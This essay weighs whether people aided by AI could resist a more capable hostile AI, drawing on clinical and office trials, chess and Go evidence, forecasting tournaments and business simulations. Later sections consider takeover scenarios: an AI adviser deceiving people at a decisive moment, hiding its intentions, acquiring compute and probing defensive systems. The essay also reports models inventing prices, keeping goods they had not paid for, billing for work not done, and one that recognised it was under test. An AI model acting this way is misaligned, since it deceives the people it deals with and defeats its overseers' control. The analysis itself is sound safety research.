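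A 2024 trial suggests that giving doctors access to an AI may not help much by itself. Ethan Goh of Stanford and his colleagues had 50 doctors work through written cases, half of them with GPT-4 and the usual references and half with only the references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%. GPT-4 by itself scored about 90%, so the doctors who had it made almost no use of its advantage, and a hospital that cared only about these scores would have done better to use GPT-4 alone.

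Newer models have a clearer lead over doctors on their own. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians at diagnosis. Microsoft's next test, at a hospital in Boston, will use its system to help decide which emergency patients need care first. Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. The doctor who examines a patient also collects the facts that the AI needs, which the simulation supplied on request.

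### Office work and software

Trials in offices have usually found that AI helps people, but they rarely test the AI alone. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Many of them submitted ChatGPT's draft unedited, so much of this improvement required people only to pass on the instructions.

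Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial the same year with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked 25% faster and produced much better results. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, in which the right answer depended on details in interview notes. On that task, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who worked alone. These skilled consultants could have solved the problem, but GPT-4's fluent answer misled many of them.

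In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The programmers' mistaken belief still matters because it shows that even experts may be unable to tell from experience whether their tools are helping.

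None of these trials measured synergy. They support Grace's point that unaided people are the wrong comparison, since in most trials the same people achieved substantially more with AI. As long as AI systems cannot reliably finish long projects by themselves, the people who direct them must be adding something.

### Ways of working that help

Synergy requires the person and the AI to each be better at some part of the task, and a way of giving each part to whichever does it better. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, which is too uncertain to be strong evidence. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI divided the work, but the experiments differed in other ways too, so the division may not be the cause.

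Another source of synergy is information that only one party has. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and people who saw its estimates could also look at a photograph of each house. Together they were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. A similar effect occurred when people and AI had the same information but different strengths at recognising images. The system's owner could easily remove the first advantage by giving the AI the photographs. People keep an informational advantage only when the information is unrecorded or they deliberately withhold it from the AI.

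Conversation also seems to work better than one-way advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, which put them ahead of the model alone. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which was right only 39% of the time alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 points.

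People also improved on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. Those who were better at working out what the model knew benefited more from using it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. This suggests organisations could improve their results by choosing or training people for this skill. But GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong, which left plenty of room for a person to help. There would be much less room with a model that answered nearly all of them correctly.

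Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not question it. These people gained when the AI was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people who had no AI.

### From scored tasks to a contest for control

These results weaken one version of the equipped-humans argument, which holds that human judgement makes a person working with an AI stronger than any AI alone. Where AI is already better at a decision, giving a person a veto has usually made the outcome worse. In a contest, each side would have a reason to leave more of its decisions to AI, and a side that kept people involved would make slower and less accurate decisions. People could still match a hostile AI by relying on AI systems of equal ability, but they would need good reason to trust those systems.

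However, accuracy on short, scored tasks measures only part of what people contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded from their meta-analysis tasks that neither humans nor AI could do alone, and a struggle for control would involve many of these. For example, an AI without robots may be able to give instructions for repairing a power station but need a technician to carry them out, and the technician may be unable to do the repair without them.

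Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, including 30 small errors that each do 1 unit of harm and one disaster that does 1,000, for a total of 1,030. A human supervisor doubles the small errors to 60 but has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster. The expected harm falls to 560, even though the pair is less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and her colleagues make the same point about medicine and bail decisions, where it may be worth involving people who catch rare but very harmful mistakes.

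It is less clear that people would catch such mistakes if an AI made them on purpose. In nearly all of these experiments, the AI's errors were accidental and spread across questions of every kind. A hostile AI adviser could give excellent advice for months, then mislead people once, when it mattered most. Even without any attempt to deceive them, the consultants and the people in the one-way advice experiment did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Grace argues that employers who cannot verify an AI's values have a reason to prefer people with simpler tools, even if those people perform somewhat worse. This gives people some protection while the performance gap is small, but competition makes the gap harder for employers to accept as it grows.

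People also start with most of the legal authority, money and physical access, none of which depends on making better decisions than an AI. A bank manager who is worse than the bank's software at spotting fraud can still freeze an account, and a technician with a key can disconnect a server they do not understand. These powers are useful only if someone recognises when to use them. A person who consults an independent AI, or checks the facts without one, is more likely to recognise this than a person whose only source of advice is the system they may need to shut down.

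## Human and computer chess since 1998

Chess players have worked with and against superior machines for longer than people in almost any other field. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and within a decade chess programs, known as engines, were stronger than any person. Juul (2010), in *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess*, quotes Kasparov's view that matches between people and computers held little interest before 1994, when the machines were too weak, or after 2004, when they were too strong.

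Players continued the contest in two other forms. They paired people with engines, which tests whether a human partner adds anything to a stronger machine. They also had engines play with fewer pieces than their human opponents, which tests how far skill can make up for missing resources.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

Kasparov came up with the first form, which he called advanced chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he recalls wanting to combine "the best of man and machine". In June 1998, he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both players could consult a computer during play. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers. Kasparov attributed the change to the computers, which he said had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are a small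 sample, but the result fits the equipped-humans argument, because an advantage in one ability counted for much less once the other side had a tool that supplied it.

In 2005 a German chess server hosted a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Players call a human-engine team a centaur. Several grandmasters entered with engines, and so did the team behind Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. Their ratings were roughly 1,700 and 1,400, far below the 2,500 typical of a grandmaster, but they were good at deciding which positions their engines should examine more deeply.

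Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, a strong player with a machine and a worse process. One tournament is thin evidence for a general rule, but it does show that the useful human skill was managing engines, a different skill from playing chess. Riedl and Weidmann found something similar with language models: the people who gained most from the model were no better than others at solving problems alone.

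### Freestyle teams compared with engines alone

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2013) looked for the human contribution in a much larger set of games. He compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments in this series, held from 2005 to 2008, with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. About half of the engine performances came from computer championships, and the rest from CEGT, a series of long matches between engines. Each performance had to include at least 100 moves.

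Regan then analysed the positions with a newer engine, Stockfish 4. He recorded how often each player chose Stockfish's preferred move, and how much worse the player's moves were on average than the preferred moves, by Stockfish's evaluation. If freestyle teams and engines had been equally good, each group would have filled about half of the top places. Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's choice. They took slightly less than half when ranked by average error. Regan attributes the shortfall to the CEGT matches, in which the engines made smaller errors than in other computer events.

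The two measures can disagree because matching ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 95 moves out of 100 and loses 0.2 pawns on each of the other five. Its average error is 0.01 pawns a move. An engine that matches on 60 moves and loses 0.01 pawns on each of the other 40 has a lower average error, 0.004 pawns a move.

An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka as the judge, which could have inflated the scores of the many freestyle teams that had played with older versions of Rybka. The switch to Stockfish removed most of this problem. But the CEGT engines had more time per move than the freestyle teams, and some teams ran several engines on several computers. The study supports the view that centaurs of that period played at least as well as engines alone, but because of these differences it can't separate what people added from what the extra hardware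 added.

Teams of humans and computers, known as centaurs, seem to have kept their advantage over engines alone for some years. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that centaurs won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle tournament and engines alone won 42, although these totals depend on how many of each took part.

### The disappearance of wins in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Players in the world championship of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) have 50 days for every ten moves and may use any engine or database. Nearly every finalist is therefore a centaur, with far more time to think than the freestyle teams had.

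Strong finalists used to win many of their games. In ICCF's *World Championship 18 Final*, which ran from 2003 to 2005, the champion won 8 games out of 14. The next table covers the *World Championship 24 Final*, the *World Championship 29 Final*, and the most recent finals. It leaves out games that ended by default or because a player died.

| Final | Games counted | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
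| 24th (2009–2012) | 133 | 32 (24%) |
| 29th (2015–2018) | 136 | 13 (10%) |
| 32nd (2020–2022), without one player | 120 | 4 (3%) |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 126 | 0 |
| 34th (from December 2024), results to August 2026 | about 57 | 0 |

The 32nd final had 17 decisive games out of 136, but one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of those 17. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, a member of the US Chess forum checked a couple of Bock's losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even. Bock may therefore have lost some of these games for reasons other than bad moves.

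A player in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, reports that the 33rd final had 126 draws and no decisive games. In the federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) counts the same 126 draws but also 10 wins, and attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. So every game that both players finished was a draw. Ten finalists shared the title because each had drawn every game except the one against Dronov.

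The federation had trouble finding players for the next final, which began with 15 instead of the usual 17. By August 2026 the players had completed 54% of their games, "unfortunately all in draws", according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026). The 35th final will not start until 2027.

### The case that people still add something

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, argues in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) that people still matter because engines are superb at tactics but poor at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. His best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards had prepared a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight, and his engine rejected it even after days of analysis. When he made the engine examine a sacrifice four moves later, it evaluated the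 position as winning for him. Lobanov often played this opening but had not seen the danger.

This example shows how a person could improve on a stronger engine. An engine cannot search every line equally deeply, so it spends little time on moves that look bad at first. Edwards had written a book about this kind of sacrifice and knew where a deeper search might find a strong move. He used the engine to test his own idea.

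Opening research may be another human contribution. In *Talking modern correspondence chess*, Nastasio (2018) interviewed Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth among correspondence players in the United States. Morrow studied opponents' past games for openings they had never had to defend properly. During a game, he listed candidate moves by type and had the engine analyze moves that neither he nor it had considered at first. He thought a player who merely copied an engine could reach a decent rating but not the top. When engines disagreed or rated several moves almost equally, he and Edwards trusted their own research over the highest engine evaluation.

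The strongest evidence for these claims comes from older engines. Tomas notes in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* that Stockfish 15 quickly refutes analysis that once took people dozens of hours with weaker engines. Edwards's later games also give his view less support. In *GM Jon Edwards*, an interview with Carter (2022), he calls computers "miserable planners" and offers his game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final as proof. He spent thousands of hours on that game, which ended in a draw after 119 moves. He won only two games in the final, one against Bock, and took the title on a tie-break of 68.25 to 68.

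Some of the few remaining wins seem to come from people overruling their engines. One participant in the Lichess discussion found that a 2024 candidates' tournament had 136 draws and only one decisive game, in which the loser had played a move outside the engine's top five suggestions. Another game, from a qualifying event, was decided by a blunder that even a weak engine spots at once. Other participants replied that human guidance is still essential in the opening, where the number of possible positions is greatest, and that wins still occur below the level of the finals. But if most of those wins follow human blunders, people mainly add risk, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' decision experiments, where people made a stronger AI's results worse.

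Better hardware could also explain some results. Edwards says that Russian players did badly in a team event because sanctions kept them from buying powerful computers. Yet three of the ten players who shared the 33rd title were Russian, and Morrow reached his ranking with a computer from 2008. Extra computing power may matter less now that a modest machine is enough to hold a draw.

A simple experiment could settle whether the person contributes anything. Someone could enter ICCF tournaments, run Stockfish for three minutes on every move, and play whatever it chose. A participant in the Lichess discussion suggests this and expects every game to be drawn, while Edwards dares people who believe that to try it.

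### Too little room to show an advantage

Such an experiment would still be hard to interpret, because near-universal draws have two explanations that are both probably true: the human partner adds little, and the game leaves well-equipped sides little room to improve. From the normal starting position, a player can win only if the opponent makes a serious mistake. When both sides almost never make one, even a perfect partner can improve almost nothing.

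Good judgement became less valuable in correspondence chess, even if people's judgement stayed the same. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) gives a draw rate of about 98% for many correspondence tournaments. That rate would result if each side lost one game in a hundred through its own mistakes and the rest were draws. A partner who prevented all of one side's mistakes would then raise its score from 50% to 50.5%, less than a tenth of a point over a 16-game final. In the 24th final, where each side lost about 12% of its games on average, the same partner would have been worth about one point, and the champion finished only half a point ahead.

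Contests between engines show that some are still stronger than others. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, the organisers choose openings in which one side has an advantage of about a pawn, so that a win and a draw are about equally likely. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, once from each side. The stronger engine sometimes wins with the better position and draws with the worse one. According to the Lichess discussion, with an advantage of 0.8 pawns, nearly all pairs of games would end in two draws.

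Correspondence players could use the same method to measure the human contribution. If centaurs played the same engine on the same hardware from these openings and still scored 50%, the person would be adding nothing. A higher score would mean that the person was contributing, but that this had been hard to see because so many games were drawn. Correspondence organisers are instead trying a new scoring system. Nickel describes a 13-player tournament, begun in November 2025, that gives extra credit in a drawn game to the player with more material left.

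Low headroom would be an obstacle for an AI attempting a takeover, because greater intelligence would give it little advantage over opponents who already had good tools. The amount of headroom outside games is a separate question, and politics and technology are less narrowly limited than chess.

### Games at material odds

Engines' superiority over people is easier to measure when the engine starts with fewer pieces. In the usual scoring, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. An engine that starts without a knight has 36.

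In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six rapid games against the engine Komodo, starting each with an extra knight, and won 5–1. His rating was about 2,500, while leading engines had ratings above 3,300. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points lower should score about 1%. Smerdon scored 83%, so the knight was worth about 1,100 rating points to him. This estimate is rough because it rests on six games and because engines' ratings come from games against other engines, as Nastasio points out.

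An advantage of 3 points in 39 can outweigh a large difference in skill because its relative size grows as pieces are traded. If each side loses 30 points' worth of pieces, 39 against 36 becomes 9 against 6, and the player with the extra knight goes from having 8% more material to having 50% more. The simpler position also gives the engine fewer chances to create difficulties for its opponent. But the player must trade pieces without blundering, so the extra knight is worth much less to a beginner than to a grandmaster.

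Smaller handicaps had not been enough for grandmasters to win. In 2007 the engine Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn in each of eight games and won 5½–2½. In 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2½–1½ in four games with handicaps worth about a pawn or a little more.

Engines have since become better at playing from behind. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best replies, so when it is a knight down, it rates nearly every move as losing and has little basis for choosing the one that is hardest to answer. From 2024, developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero released versions trained for games in which they start with pieces missing. These versions avoid exchanges and steer towards complicated positions in which people are likely to make mistakes. At knight odds, they have beaten many grandmasters in blitz,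 where each player has only a few minutes, and one version won most of its blitz games against Nakamura. Even without a queen, they can often beat ordinary club players in blitz.

The handicap an engine can overcome therefore depends on the opponent and the time allowed. Against grandmasters, engines could overcome a handicap of about a pawn in the rapid matches of 2007 and 2016, but Komodo could not overcome a knight handicap in 2020. In blitz, engines can now beat most grandmasters even after giving up a knight. More time helps the human player, who can check each exchange before making it. This suggests that people facing a more capable AI would benefit more from their extra resources if they slowed events down and kept them simple.

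### How weak programs beat a superhuman one at Go

Go players have found a way to beat a superhuman program without extra material. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source program much stronger than any person. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

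The attacking program was bad at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method from the program's games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

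KataGo is better than every person at ordinary Go, but it lacked overall dominance even within that one game because some responses beat it. High average performance can hide a weakness that opponents rarely find by accident.

The flaw was hard to repair. KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that version. They also tried training the program repeatedly against new attackers and replacing its neural network with a different type. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won most of their games against each repaired program, usually with another version of the same ring.

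The attackers had advantages that people might not have in a real contest. They could consult KataGo's network during training and play it millions of times, while KataGo stayed the same and its defeats had no consequences. Developers have similar access to an AI system before they release it, so they could look for such weaknesses in advance, but people would have far fewer attempts during a conflict. An AI could also search the same way for flaws in the AI systems that defend banks or power grids, and a flaw known only to the attacker would make those defences much weaker than their test results suggest.

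### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Engines had overtaken the best players by about 2005, and by the early 2020s a human partner no longer made a visible difference in the top correspondence events. People who work alongside AI may therefore have only a limited number of years in which their judgement adds much. Chess can't show how long that period would be in other fields, because engines improved under fixed rules and with instant, unambiguous feedback on every game.

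The odds games give people a better reason for confidence, because a struggle for control would not begin with equal forces. People would start with nearly all the money, weapons and legal authority, a much larger advantage than one knight. But an AI could earn money, steal computing power or persuade people to help it, whereas a chess engine cannot use its opponent's pieces. Shogi, the Japanese form of chess, is a closer comparison, because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. A large initial advantage in resources is less secure when such transfers are easy. Wars provide more direct evidence of how far greater numbers can make up for lower quality.

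Both players in chess also see the whole board and know they are playing. An AI preparing to seize power could hide its resources and intentions. People who didn't know they had an opponent would not benefit from having more resources, and they might give the AI more access in the meantime.

The fixed rules of chess also limit both sides. A losing player cannot unplug the engine, add new pieces or switch to a different game, but governments could shut down data centres or change the law. An AI might develop a weapon or a form of fraud that nobody had prepared for. Finally, a chess player can be slightly worse for the whole game and still draw. Defenders might not have that margin in a field such as biological warfare if attack there is much easier than defence.

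## Forecasting, planning and the limits of intelligence

Once both sides in correspondence chess had strong engines, better judgement hardly improved their results, because there were few mistakes left to prevent. In two essays from 2022, Barak and Edelman, and separately Grace, argue that greater intelligence may also add little outside games. Barak and Edelman argue that the distant future is too unpredictable for brilliant long-term plans. Grace argues that people owe their power mostly to things other than individual intelligence. Four years of AI progress now make it possible to test parts of both arguments.

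### Prediction at longer horizons

Barak and Edelman start from the fact that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go, until a sophisticated method does no better than a simple rule. A weather model predicts tomorrow's temperature much more accurately than the seasonal average does, but it has almost no advantage for a day two months away.

In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so extra skill extends the useful forecast only slightly. Suppose errors double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise allow about ten more doublings, which extends the useful forecast by about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

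Barak and Edelman expect economies and societies to behave similarly, because they contain many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another. They therefore expect AI to be far more valuable as an engineer, whose finished work someone can check, than as a chief executive, whose strategies take years to show results.

Barak and Edelman also expect human leaders to benefit from much of the strategic insight that AI has. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so an AI adviser could propose a plan, explain how it would raise market share, and leave the decision to a person. This would not work for a plan like a deep queen sacrifice in chess, whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and replies. But they think the real world is too unpredictable for such plans to be very useful.

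### Cognitive scores of Swedish leaders

As evidence, they cite average scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance examination, from research by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
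| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1% of the population on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. But heads of large companies score lower than doctors, despite earning three times as much.

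The data could never have shown that. The army uses a nine-point scale with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so even a group in which everyone had the top score would average only two standard deviations above the mean. Executives' scores also rise with company size, which suggests that ability matters to some extent. Doctors could score higher than executives even if intelligence were equally useful in both jobs, because medical schools choose students largely by academic results, while company boards also look for experience and contacts.

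The Swedish figures show that a person can lead a large company without exceptional test scores. They provide very little evidence about minds outside the human range, which might think fifty times as fast as a person or work as a thousand copies. Grace replies to a related objection, that people are too similar in intelligence for the differences to show their effect. She notes that the best and worst chess players differ by about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random may be from 400 to 2,800. So people can differ greatly in ability without the most able taking control, though even the best chess player has only one body and 24 hours in a day.

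### Accumulated knowledge and cooperation

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of people discovered and passed on, and from banks, markets and communications that let strangers work together.

On this view, an AI somewhat smarter than a person should not be expected to produce technology somewhat better than humanity's. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. An AI that matched von Neumann would contribute a lot to one project, but to outdo a whole society it would have to do as much work as a society does.

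Grace points out that a person's power also depends on being employed, trusted, able to own property and entitled to vote, and that people may not grant these things to AI systems. If an AI's wages go to its owner, even excellent work brings it no wealth. She sees no good reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs an opponent's advantages in money, allies and legal standing. Among people, intelligence seems to have a modest effect. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

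But she makes large concessions. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily outdo people at absorbing humanity's recorded knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, accumulated knowledge and cooperation would favour AI at least as much as individual intelligence does. She also thinks that AI systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations probably could take over.

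The cultural-knowledge argument is strong against a single system slightly above human level but much weaker against a large population of copies. Such a population could form a society with specialists, companies and a shared store of discoveries, and its members would need to trust only one another. Some human knowledge would still be hard to obtain because it exists in unwritten habits or in the design of a factory. AI systems could learn much of it on the job, but only while people let them do those jobs.

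### Headroom outside games

Grace gives several reasons why a task may have little headroom. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. A fork already provides perhaps 95% of the value that any fork could, so a brilliant designer can add little. Weather forecasting has little headroom because the weather is so complicated that even a much better forecaster soon reaches the limits of predictability. Headroom is greater where human methods are inefficient, as with mental arithmetic, or where the speed of thought determines how fast the work gets done. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but considers the question open.

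Contests are a special case because their outcomes depend on relative skill. If superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defence lawyers, verdicts may stay much as they are now. But if one side has a better lawyer, a small difference in skill can decide the case. Limited room for absolute improvement is therefore little protection against a slightly better opponent. How often a slight edge wins depends on how decisive skill is, which the exponent r in the contest formula measures.

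### Acting without long-range forecasts

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, whereas the essay would have to rule out all of them. The attack on KataGo did succeed with a single strategy, but the attacking program had practised against KataGo itself. An AI planning a coup could not rehearse against the real government.

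Planners can also manage without prediction by correcting their course often. Suppose chance events push a project off course by about 1 unit a day in random directions. After 100 days it will typically be about 10 units off, because random errors grow with the square root of time. Correcting it every 25 days limits the typical drift between corrections to about 5 units, and correcting it daily limits the drift to about 1. Daily correction works equally well however long the project lasts, but it requires quick feedback. An AI can change a price in a second but may have to wait months to learn whether the change drove customers away.

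Speed might also shorten the time a plan takes. If an AI could do in two months what takes people five years, it would need to forecast only two months ahead. If the slow steps are physical, such as building factories, it would still face most of the original uncertainty.

### AI forecasters against experts

Forecasting tournaments test foresight directly. Organisers often use the Brier score to grade forecasts. It is (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The standard human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

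The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask how a series such as a share price will change, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms, mostly concern one-off events. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave November 2026 as its central projection for when AI would match superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

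This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and updated little, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

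Market prices are a further complication, since entrants may see a recent price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only two came close, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores about 50 and repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Most AI entries therefore seem to add no information beyond the market price.

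The forecasting platform Metaculus recruits people separately for each tournament. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, all of which resolved within about five months. The table shows the bots' average score against the professionals. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

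| Tournament | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither 2026 gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters lowered the AI side's score.

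The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are now close, though he works with an AI forecasting company. He attributes their performance mainly to thoroughness, since an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For example, one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

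Few forecasting results are broken down by time horizon. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), some models were more accurate than market prices when an event was further away, but the market was more accurate in the last hours because its prices reflected breaking news faster. This is the opposite of AI having an advantage only at short range, but the study's horizons are far too short to test plans that take years.

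The near-tie has two possible explanations. People and AI may both be approaching the limit of what anyone can predict, as Barak and Edelman would expect, or AI may be passing the human level as it continues to improve. Organisers could test this by asking people and AI the same questions a week, a year and five years before the answers are known. If AI pulled ahead on the one-week forecasts but never on the five-year ones, that would strongly support the horizon argument. Even if AI only matched experts, it could make thousands of forecasts at once, though equipped humans could buy that advantage too.

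### Running a business

Business simulations test planning as well as prediction. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each step was simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Some runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini still earned more than the human baseline.

The second version lasts a simulated year, starts with $500, and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists GPT-6 Astra first, with an average final balance of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, and puts the best model at about a quarter of that. Nobody has reported a person earning $63,000.

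*MerchantBench* compared eight models with human participants in a year-long simulation of an online shop. Across 48 model runs, the best configuration ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. People therefore still seem to have a large lead in this kind of work, even though AI can finish programming tasks that take a person a week.

Low scores can also reflect how a model reacts to being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on the second vending test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised that it was being tested and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It also placed small orders, so it missed bulk discounts.

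AI agents have done worse at running real businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and a computer and earned nothing in 72 hours. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and most were idle the majority of the time. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that Andon Labs then gave three leading models five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money in 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Neither test had a human comparison group, and few people could make a new company profitable in three days.

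### Negotiation

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and then move their armies at the same time. Over 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later studied about two dozen games between Cicero and people, and found that it won mainly through better tactics and was worse than people at deception and persuasion.

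Newer models deceive readily in commercial bargaining. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices to get discounts and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. When the three models ran competing vending machines at the same location, none of them colluded. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games and ended with $10,530 on average, about $2,400 more than either rival. These games had no human players, so they don't show whether such tactics would work on people, who can sue, warn others or stop trading.

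### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman's claims about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results, are the part of their argument that has aged worst. They wrote that it had had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings, and that long tasks were a fundamental obstacle. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system reaches the reward 37% of the time in a 100-step task but only 0.004% of the time in a 1,000-step task, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

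Developers have since found ways to reduce the problem. They start with a language model that already completes some of the tasks, reward it for work that a program can check, and move on to longer tasks as it improves. The model can also correct its mistakes, so a wrong step doesn't always make it fail. Reinforcement learning now helps produce models that work through week-long software projects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies it to forecasting, where detailed examples of correct reasoning are hard to collect.

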